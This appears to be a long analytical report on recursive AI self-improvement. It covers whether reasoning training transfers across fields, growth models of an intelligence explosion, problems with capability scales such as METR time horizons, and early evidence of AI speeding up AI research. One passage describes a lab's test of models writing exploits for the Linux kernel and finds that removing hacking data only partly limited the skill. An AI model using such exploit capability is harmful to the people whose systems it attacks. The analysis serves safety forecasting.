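These experiments don't show whether improvement transfers to work that a program can't check, such as judging a legal strategy or deciding which research question deserves a year of effort. Cheng and colleagues' eighteen tests, including those for conversation and safety, all use automatic scoring. People or other AI models could grade the work that a program can't check, before and after training on mathematics, but neither of the two Qwen studies did this.

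### What reinforcement learning changes

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) helps explain why the training method matters. Two models were trained on artificial logic problems, one by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning. The first solved 97 percent of new problems of the same type and the second 90 percent, but only the second improved on other tests. A third model had the same kind of practice as the second, but its rewards didn't depend on whether its answers were right, and it didn't improve on other tests either. So improving on other tests took more than practice and skill on the puzzles; the model also needed feedback on which of its own attempts were correct.

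Cheng and colleagues propose that this kind of training changes which strategies a model prefers, which could help with some new tasks and hurt with others. In a simplified version of their theory, suppose the original model uses strategy A on a new kind of task 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent. Training on mathematics rewards A and B and eliminates C. Suppose also that only one strategy works on the new task, and that the model always carries it out correctly. If that strategy is B, the success rate rises from 30 percent to 0.3/(0.5 + 0.3), or 37.5 percent. If it is C, the success rate falls from 20 percent to zero.

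To check this against real solutions, they compared 16 attempts by each model at each of 240 questions, using another AI model to sort the attempts by strategy. The original Qwen used an average of 3.24 strategies per question, while the trained model used 2.66. But about 13 percent of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that the original hadn't tried on that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original's attempts compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's attempts used a much faster search.

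Training might have taught the model those strategies, or the original model might have used them occasionally if given more attempts. Giving each model 1,024 attempts per problem produced mixed evidence. On AIME 2024, training doubled the success rate for a single attempt but reduced the share of problems solved at least once from 90 to 83 percent. On BoxNet, which wasn't part of the training, that share rose from 34 to 51 percent. Some transfer may therefore consist of using existing abilities more reliably, which can produce large gains at first but has a limit.

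### Removing data about hacking

Researchers can also leave out the training for one ability and measure how much of that ability remains. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, left cyberattack material out of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse of the model, which it planned to let anyone download. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a version trained with the material solved 90.5 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test, and the released version solved 81 percent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3 percent.

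*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes a demanding test in which the model gets the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a compiled copy and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It has three attempts to write an attack that lets it run any code. Moonshot noticed that the ability to write such attacks rose steadily with more training, so it removed security material from two stages of training and kept the general programming tasks.

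At face value, the released model kept 83 percent of the improvement over K3 without the material on hacking. This suggests that most of the improvement came from getting better at programming and at long tasks generally, as one would expect in what Epoch AI calls a deep world. It also suggests that leaving out dangerous material is a weak safeguard when a model is good at related skills.

The result has several other explanations. The removal covered two later stages of training, so the model could still have learned a lot about security from its initial training on text. General programming data is also full of bug reports and repairs, from which a model learns where software breaks. Writing an attack is close to ordinary programming, since both require reading unfamiliar code, finding a mistake and testing a program until it works. That would make this near transfer, which is weak evidence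 that a model would also improve at medicine or diplomacy.

K3 is also a poor baseline. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of domains, so the rise from 33 to 81 percent reflects many changes. K3 may also have been worse at hacking than its general ability would suggest. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links its low scores to allegations that Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. If those outputs included few attacks, K3 could have learned Fable's programming skills without its hacking skills, and a little more practice might have brought its hacking up to the level of its programming.

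Finally, the test may be very small. The published scores match 19, 17 and 7 correct answers out of 21, and a rival model's 85.7 percent matches 18. If there were 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer without the data, which could easily be chance. The true effect of removing the data might then be anything from zero to much more than 9.5 points. The improvement over K3 would be ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

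### From better research to better everything

Experiments on humans are evidence against the idea that practicing one demanding mental task strengthens a general ability. Adults who spend weeks on memory exercises improve mainly at those exercises. If an AI system's mind worked like a human one, and it improved at research only by practicing research, we should not expect it to become a good doctor as well.

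But self-improvement doesn't have to resemble practice. An AI that does AI research could change how its successor learns, which no psychologist has been able to do to a person. The training studies therefore don't test the kind of change that matters most to the argument. They do show that even a correlation of 0.8 between two abilities is a poor guide to whether training one will improve the other.

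The AI experiments are more relevant, although the controlled ones trained fairly small models briefly. They suggest that if a company trained its models only to do AI research, the models would probably also get better at mathematics and programming, perhaps get better at science and planning, and show small, unpredictable gains and losses in other abilities. That isn't enough to support the last step of the argument. Training might transfer more in larger models, but the experiments on Qwen and Gemma can't show whether it does.

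A company could instead use its AI researchers to find better training methods and then apply those methods in every field. Moonshot says that additional reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains brought gains in all of them. This resembles schooling, where teaching many subjects produces broad gains without much need for transfer between them. Better research ability could then improve abilities in other fields, but only where the company has suitable tasks and a way to tell good work from bad. Abilities in different fields could improve at very different speeds, because a program can check software in seconds, whereas doctors may need years to learn whether a treatment prevents heart disease.

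## Growth equations for self-improvement and the scales they depend on

Whether recursive self-improvement speeds up progress depends on two opposing effects: better AI researchers get more done, but the discoveries that remain are harder to make. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the balance between them as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

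Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Suppose an AI does all the work of improving itself, and its optimization power doubles whenever its intelligence doubles. Each doubling of intelligence then doubles the AI's rate of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves the rate unchanged if recalcitrance doubles too.

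Yudkowsky had asked a similar question a year earlier in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He wanted to know the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much ability an AI gains by working on itself, and how much more it gains by using that new ability to improve itself again. Neither idea produces a forecast until someone quantifies the two effects, which researchers have recently tried to do with equations from economics.

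### The power-law equation

Most of these growth models come down to

dA/dt = kA^r.

A is some measure of the AI's capability, dA/dt is how fast it is rising, and k is a constant. The exponent r describes the feedback. Each time A doubles, its percentage growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(r − 1), so the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes one year.

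| r | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Takes twice as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | Takes 15 percent longer | 20 years |
| 1 | Takes the same time | 10 years |
| 1.3 | Takes 19 percent less time | 4.7 years |
| 2 | Takes half as long | Just under 2 years |

When r is 0, A rises in a straight line, and when r is 1, it grows exponentially. When r is below 1, A still grows without limit, although researchers often say that self-improvement "fizzles out" in this case. At an r of 0.8, a thousandfold increase takes only 20 years. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. When r is 1.3, A becomes infinite after 5.3 years, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The model has to stop matching reality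 before the singularity, although it might fit well until AI is far more capable than it is today.

### Deriving the exponent

The usual derivation starts from a theory of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In his semi-endogenous growth model, technology A improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.7, twice as many researchers make progress only 2^0.7, or 1.6, times as fast. The exponent β describes how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of technology lowers its growth rate by 24 percent. If β is 0.9, the growth rate falls by 46 percent.

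Now suppose that AIs do all the research, and let A be how efficiently they use computing power (compute). The amount of research labor is then L = C × A, where C is the compute available to run them. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β).

If C is fixed, this is the power-law equation with r = 1 + λ − β. When λ = 0.7, a β of 0.4 gives r = 1.3 and growth heads toward infinity, while a β of 0.9 gives r = 0.8 and each doubling takes longer than the last. With a fixed number of human researchers, the exponents would be 0.6 and 0.1, so automation raises the exponent by λ in both cases.

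### Estimates and their critics

Since r exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, researchers usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Its threshold is also 1. Many of them also write r for this ratio, but it is different from the r used here. In the two cases above, the ratio is 1.75 and 0.78. A ratio of 2 means that doubling total research effort makes AI software four times as efficient.

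Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from automated research could outweigh diminishing returns. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared the number of research papers with efficiency gains in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and their central estimates of the ratio lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI does all AI research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half if the ratio stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared.

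Ho and Whitfill have much less confidence in their estimates than this calculation requires. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas that language researchers borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's models, which came largely from computer vision. Their second method uses OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Compute spending grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 per year and staff at 0.85. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, research inputs grew at about 1.15. The efficiency of language models grew at about 1.1, so the ratio is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, just below the threshold.

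The need for compute is a bigger problem for the high estimates. Researchers need it to run experiments as well as AI workers, and better software doesn't add chips. Under a standard formula for combining labor with equipment, a two-thirds weight on compute means extra labor has only a third of the effect. Ho and Whitfill would then divide every estimate by three, which lowers 1.2 to 0.4 and 1.9 to 0.63.

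Under a formula with stricter limits, adding labor eventually stops helping. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a version in which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. That limit rules out a singularity but would still allow a year of progress in about 12 days. Economists chose such formulas to describe factories and whole economies, and nobody knows which one suits AI research. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed because it's unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs or whether small ones remain informative.

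Compute can also grow. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds research in other parts of the economy and lets higher output fund more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and the differences come more from assumptions about compute than from the data on papers or staff. None of the estimates makes an explosion certain or implausible.

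### What the growing quantity is

The derivation works only if A measures efficiency, since it assumes that doubling A doubles the supply of research labor. Ord observes that recent growth models therefore describe an efficiency explosion or "labour explosion", not an explosion of intelligence. If A rose a thousandfold, the company could run a thousand times as many copies, but none would need to be a better researcher than the first AI.

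More copies can't always replace a better researcher. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably have little effect on the world. Tadepalli makes the same point about people, arguing that if only the total amount of labor mattered, enough first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Ord thinks the efficiency model gives a rough lower bound, because AIs could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably do so when that worked better. The bound holds only if the first AIs can already do all the research, as the derivation assumes. Ho and Whitfill aren't sure which way a model of intelligence would differ. A more intelligent researcher might be worth far more than an extra one, but intelligence may have grown much more slowly than efficiency.

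Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, which here means the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. The remaining tasks, which humans do, slow the whole process. Using Tadepalli's figure for how easily one task can substitute for another, AI that could do half of the tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, however many copies ran. At 90 percent of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold. Raising capability alone isn't enough either, because a fixed supply of compute would have to be spread across more and more tasks.

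An explosion therefore requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52), which is why only about half of the simulations end in an explosion. The share rises from none in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the speed of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better could change the forecast more than anything else in the calculation.

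### Generation time

These equations treat improvement as continuous, like a bank account that earns interest at every instant. But a discovery speeds up research only after someone builds it into a new AI system or tool. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time and shows that it determines whether a singularity is possible.

If A starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², it becomes infinite after one year. If each generation instead takes a full year and adds A² to A, then A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite on every date. Bigger gains per generation wouldn't change that, because only a finite number of equally long generations can fit into any period.

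Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if generations get shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an early form of Chalmers's speed explosion, in which the doublings of computing speed take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years in total. Adding a fixed amount in each generation, instead of doubling, would also lead to infinity by the end of the fourth year. But the generations have to shorten quickly enough. If they took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total would grow without limit, and no singularity would occur.

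Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If every generation in Solomonoff's example had to take at least three months, the doublings would take 24, 12, 6, 3, 3, 3, … months. After four years, computers would be 32 times as fast instead of infinitely fast, and their speed would then grow sixteenfold every year.

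Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different growth model. Burtsev defines a reproduction number that compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder later research has become. If the number is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows with each development cycle, but by at most a factor of that number. With a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle, the effect could at most quadruple each year, no matter how much the company spent. Developers might shorten the cycle by improving an existing AI system instead of training a new one, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far this can go.

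Ord thinks it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Automation would first shorten the time between generations of AI, making growth faster than exponential. Once that time couldn't get any shorter, growth would be exponential but very fast. It would then level off as AI approached some limit, such as the best that its hardware or training data allowed.

Nobody could tell from a few months of data whether growth was heading for a singularity. If A grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, its growth rate could keep rising by ten points a month forever without A becoming infinite, though economists who use the power-law equation would take the same figures as a sign of a singularity. Rapid self-improvement can also be dangerous without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's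 worth of progress.

### How the choice of scale changes the curve

Intelligence has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth can depend entirely on how people assign numbers to it. Efficiency does have one, because a system that is ten times as efficient needs a tenth of the compute for the same work.

Imagine an AI whose error rate on some kind of task falls steadily from 100 percent to zero over a year. Let t be the fraction of the year that has passed. One researcher measures the average number of tasks the AI attempts per error, A = 1/(1 − t). Another measures the share of tasks it gets right, B = 1 − 1/A = t.

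| Time (years) | A: tasks per error | B: share of tasks right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1 | Infinite | 1 |

The first researcher sees an explosion, in which A follows the power-law equation with r = 2 and becomes infinite at the end of the year. The second sees a straight line (r = 0) that stops at a perfect score. Both researchers describe the same AI correctly. Ord gives a similar example and uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes only from the choice of measure.

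Other changes of scale have smaller effects. Replacing A with its square changes an exponent r of 1.3 to 1.15 and one of 0.8 to 0.9, so r stays on the same side of 1. Tadepalli estimates ratios instead of separate exponents partly because the level of technology "has no natural units". Taking the logarithm of A turns exponential growth into a straight line, but if A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does so on the same date. Ord shows that two measures always agree about a singularity if each grows without limit whenever the other does. A and B don't meet this condition because B can never exceed 1.

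The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as the step from 20 to 30, so Celsius is an interval scale. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero on the Celsius scale is the freezing point of water. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, so its ratios are meaningful too. Claims about AI progress differ in which of these properties they require a scale to have.

| Claim | What the scale has to get right |
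|---|---|
| One system is ahead of another on a given date | Order |
| A system passed a fixed mark in March | Order |
| This year's gain was bigger than last year's | Order and equal steps |
| Progress is accelerating | Order and equal steps |
| One system is twice as capable as another | Order, equal steps and a true zero |
| Capability is growing exponentially | Order, equal steps and a true zero |

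In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis (2026) argues that every current measure of AI capability does little more than rank systems correctly. A runner who finishes a race in half the time is twice as fast, but a pupil who answers six questions out of ten correctly isn't 50 percent better at mathematics than one who answers four, even though the score is 50 percent higher.

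IQ scores have the same problem. They are based on ranks, so the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. If testers had chosen a lopsided curve instead of a bell curve, everyone would keep the same rank, but the gaps between their scores would change.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index works much like a modern IQ test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that an AI model's score on a benchmark is

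score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. They then search for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This lets them compare models that never took the same test.

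Rearranging the formula gives α(C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score)). On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a model that scores 88 percent is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2 units, above the difficulty, and a model that scores 27 percent is about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. With a slope of 2, the same scores would put them only about 1.5 units apart.

The zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary, and choosing them is as harmless as choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Ho and colleagues set the WinoGrande benchmark's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which gives GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. For the published index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

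The shape of the curve matters more, because it determines which gains count as equal. On the curve that Ho and colleagues use, going from 88 to 98 percent is almost as big a gain as going from 50 to 88. If scores rose with capability in a straight line, it would be about a quarter as big. According to Lewis, the data hardly favor either shape, since the two explain 86 and 87 percent of the variation in scores. The broad trend would look much the same with another curve, as Lewis concedes, but the sizes of particular jumps depend more on which curve is used.

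Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Yet in the original analysis, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many users had found the earlier jump more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested two explanations. Many models had come out between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so people saw the change in small steps, and the data on early models were sparse. Lewis argues instead that the size of a gap depends on the assumed curve and needn't match anything else people care about. Deciding between these explanations would require an independent measure of how big a jump in capability is.

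### How time horizons work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a more concrete unit. It measures how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve to the chance of success on a task that takes people time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α).

Here h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, and α is how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and α is 1, the model has a 50 percent chance of success on a one-hour task, an 80 percent chance on a 15-minute task and a 20 percent chance on a four-hour task. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 15 minutes. A time horizon doesn't measure how long the AI itself works, which may be much less.

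Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, while the Epoch index has risen roughly in a straight line. These aren't conflicting findings about AI. Ho and colleagues found that for models with both scores, the formula

time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

predicts the horizon from the index fairly well. The leading models gained about 0.55 units a year on the original scale of the index, so their horizons multiplied by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year. The same progress looks steady on one chart and explosive on the other.

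Lewis argues that reading time horizons as amounts of capability exaggerates progress. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. On that reading, a single version update added more capability than the entire history of AI before it. Lewis finds this absurd and prefers to use the logarithm of the horizon. The time a person needs for a task seems to rise exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in the difficulty an AI can handle would produce exponential growth in its time horizon.

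The absurdity shows that anyone who calls AI capability exponential because of time horizons has already assumed that capability is proportional to the horizon in hours. It isn't a proof, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its whole past, which is unremarkable for a bank balance.

The time horizon could even become infinite without an intelligence explosion. Ord points out that this would happen if an AI completed METR-style tasks of any length with perfect reliability. The AI might still be poor at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas, which those tasks don't measure.

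Changes in the tests can also look like changes in AI. Both the index and time horizons began rising faster in 2024, but they may not be independent evidence of an acceleration. Lewis suggests that both sped up because developers were introducing models that reason at length before answering, while researchers were introducing many new benchmarks that reward reasoning. On average, benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. The formula corrects for different slopes only if every benchmark follows the same curve.

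METR's measure also combines a set of very short software tasks with a set of longer ones. If an AI's reliability on single steps improves from 90 to 95 percent, its success rate on ten-step tasks rises from 35 to 60 percent, assuming errors are independent. The acceleration in time horizons starts near the point where the leading models had mastered most of the short tasks, so the change in task length may explain it. Lewis calls this explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration could leave the same pattern. Still, because the way the tasks were combined could produce the bend in both charts, they don't count as separate pieces of evidence for a real acceleration.

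### Hours, money and research output as units

One could reply that capability doesn't need a scale of its own, because useful work already has natural units. Task length has a true zero, and employers pay for labor by the hour. Lewis takes seriously the possibility that steady progress on a test represents exponentially growing ability, which people perceive on a logarithmic scale, as they do loudness and brightness.

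However, the hours a task takes depend on who does it. On tasks from METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired. If experts were ten times as fast at everything, every time horizon would shrink by the same factor and the rate of growth wouldn't change. But suppose experts took half as long as other people on one-hour tasks and a tenth as long on 40-hour tasks. An AI whose horizon rose from 1 hour to 40 by the slower group's standard would have gone only from half an hour to 4 hours by the experts', an eightfold gain instead of a fortyfold one. The doubling time therefore also depends on the comparison group.

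Longer horizons also don't bring proportional gains in useful work. Lewis notes that while horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of software engineers found effects ranging from a 20 percent slowdown to a 20 percent speedup when they used AI.

Lewis considers money the least bad unit. The price customers will pay for a better AI model shows how much they value the improvement, and people already understand why a doubling of unemployment matters. But money measures value, which isn't the same as capability. A model slightly better than its rivals might win most of the customers, and fierce competition could push down the price of a much better one. A company that used its best AI only for its own research would have no sales from it.

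Research output is the measure closest to what the growth models need. Burtsev measures research capability by the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a given standard. If the cost of every task fell from $1,000 to $100, capability would rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. Equal steps on this scale have a clear meaning because each is the same percentage cut in cost. Burtsev doesn't present this as a universal scale of intelligence. A fixed set of tasks doesn't measure how well AI does on research that nobody has thought of yet, and a task that no AI can do at any price has no cost to compare.

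Researchers might still develop a better scale. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings, and scientists developed the modern temperature scale by improving their instruments and theories together over a long time. Lewis raises this comparison but thinks the task will be harder in AI, partly because AI researchers have few fixed points like the boiling point of water.

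### Defining takeoff by outcomes

Predictions about takeoff don't require such a scale. Burtsev treats takeoff as the time from when an AI first passes a threshold for AGI to when one first passes a higher threshold for superintelligence (ASI). Using Genewein and colleagues' definitions of AGI and ASI, for example, anyone could date both events without deciding how far apart the thresholds are in intelligence, because every scale that ranks systems in the same order gives the same dates.

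Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less. This definition also doesn't depend on the choice of capability scale, because it compares the dates on which AI reaches the same level with and without automated research. But nobody can observe when AI would have reached that level without automated research. A company could instead compare this month's progress with last year's, but those gains start from different levels of capability, so comparing them again requires a scale with equal steps.

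In 2018, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economists already measure output, though they too have to decide how to compare new products with old ones. This definition suits people who want to know how much warning the world will get, but it could miss a takeoff inside one company, whose AI might become far superhuman before it visibly affected the economy.

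Defining takeoff by outcomes moves the difficulty from the scale to the choice of milestones for its start and end. Suppose AI matches the median adult, then matches skilled professionals three years later and outperforms large teams of experts six months after that. Takeoff lasts three and a half years if it starts at the first milestone but six months if it starts at the second, so two forecasters who agree on all three dates could still disagree about whether it was fast.

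## What the use of AI in AI research shows so far

AI companies now use their own systems for much of their research and have begun to publish figures on how well this works. Nearly all of these figures measure research ability. People often cite them as evidence that recursive self-improvement has begun, but that phrase can refer to four claims, each of which needs a different kind of test.

| Claim | What would test it |
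|---|---|
| AI does more of the research | The share of research tasks that AI completes without help |
| Research goes faster | The pace of progress, compared with what people would have managed without AI |
| Each generation of AI improves the next by more | The gains that successive AIs produce from the same starting point with the same resources |
| The gains spread to other domains | Performance in other fields after an improvement in research ability alone |

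A company could hand half of its research tasks to AI without speeding up if its researchers were mostly waiting for computers to finish their experiments.

### How much of the research AI does

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (September 2026). Hours worked don't measure how much the agents accomplish, so OpenAI also estimates how long each delegated task would take a person and whether the agent succeeded. In a November report with the same title, OpenAI found that its agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

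AI agents' success depends heavily on the kind of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. If failures were independent, agents would complete a project that needed one task of each kind about one time in five (0.79 × 0.25). This unevenness fits Drexler's expectation that AI would take over research one service at a time.

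*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the best public models reach 50 percent time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months.

Those 27 hours are roughly nine times the length of the tasks that OpenAI's agents succeed at about half the time. Part of the gap may come from whose speed is used to measure task length. Experts can be much faster than the people METR hires, and OpenAI's tasks come from work that its researchers know well. Real research tasks also have vaguer instructions and no automatic check.

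Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap discredits forecasts based on METR's chart. He compares the task lengths at which models succeed 80 percent of the time, and those he infers from the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data for the same models. He considers the objection that researchers sometimes ask for things that nobody could do. If 15 percent of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall. Naam's ratio may therefore exaggerate the gap, but it would be a worse mistake to read 27 hours as the length of job that a researcher can delegate without supervision.

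METR also finds long time horizons increasingly hard to measure. Timing two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of skilled work. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the rest take (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). The newest models failed so few tasks that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

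The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which the public data can't rule out. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

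Researchers have to choose experiments as well as complete tasks that others have chosen. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this choice in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, but a fixed coding agent runs them, so a model can't win just by being a better programmer. Compared with the best expert attempt on each task, from a group of 24 experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. Efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

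This matters for the growth equations, in which a shortage of compute for experiments was a major reason to expect automated research to stall. If the result held for AI research in general, a company that let the model choose its experiments would learn as much as one with expert researchers and 2.3 times the compute. But eight tasks are a small sample, and a ratio like this can only be calculated when someone can score the results.

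Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote in August.

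### Whether research goes faster

If researchers spend half their time writing code, and progress needs code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would at most double the pace of research. Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies this kind of reasoning to the growth of code output at Anthropic. If code output more than doubles under these assumptions, researchers must be using code differently, perhaps to test ideas they would once have dropped. Progress may then increase by much less than code output.

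Counts of experiments have a similar weakness. In August, OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but the company's compute had also grown a lot.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a randomized trial that avoids this problem. Participants had eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because METR assigned the models at random, the difference can't come from better researchers choosing the better model. But the trial was a pilot with one short, easily scored task, and it compared two AIs rather than comparing AI with no AI.

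The broadest estimate is METR's, which covers Anthropic as a whole. Using internal information, METR estimated that the company's AI progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into an AI-driven speedup of 1.7, which matches counting 80 percent of a doubling as 2^0.8. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of so large a speedup by November below 4 percent, even in their most aggressive model.

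This is the best evidence that AI is speeding up research as a whole, and outsiders can't check most of it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. A speedup of 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, would mean that AI is a useful research tool, while a speedup of 3 times would mean that a year's progress takes four months.

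Both figures could be reached without full automation. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

### Whether each generation improves the next by more

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose a company's next advance would take people a year without AI, and AI makes the company 1.7 times as fast. The advance then takes about seven months. If the one after that needs three times as much work and the newer AI gives a speedup of 2.5, it takes about 14 months, so progress slows even though AI contributes more than before.

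Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of research on self-improving agents, offer a way to separate these effects. They write one round of improvement as

X⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = I⁽ᵏ⁾(X⁽ᵏ⁾; Φ⁽ᵏ⁾).

k is the round number, and X is whatever changes, such as a model, the software around it or the environment it practices in. I is the improver, the mechanism that proposes, tests and selects changes. Φ is the feedback that guides the improver, which may come from people, results in the environment or other AIs. Self-improvement is recursive in their sense only if the improver itself gets better. A company could release a better model every quarter using the same improver, so a series of better models doesn't show that the improver has gotten better.

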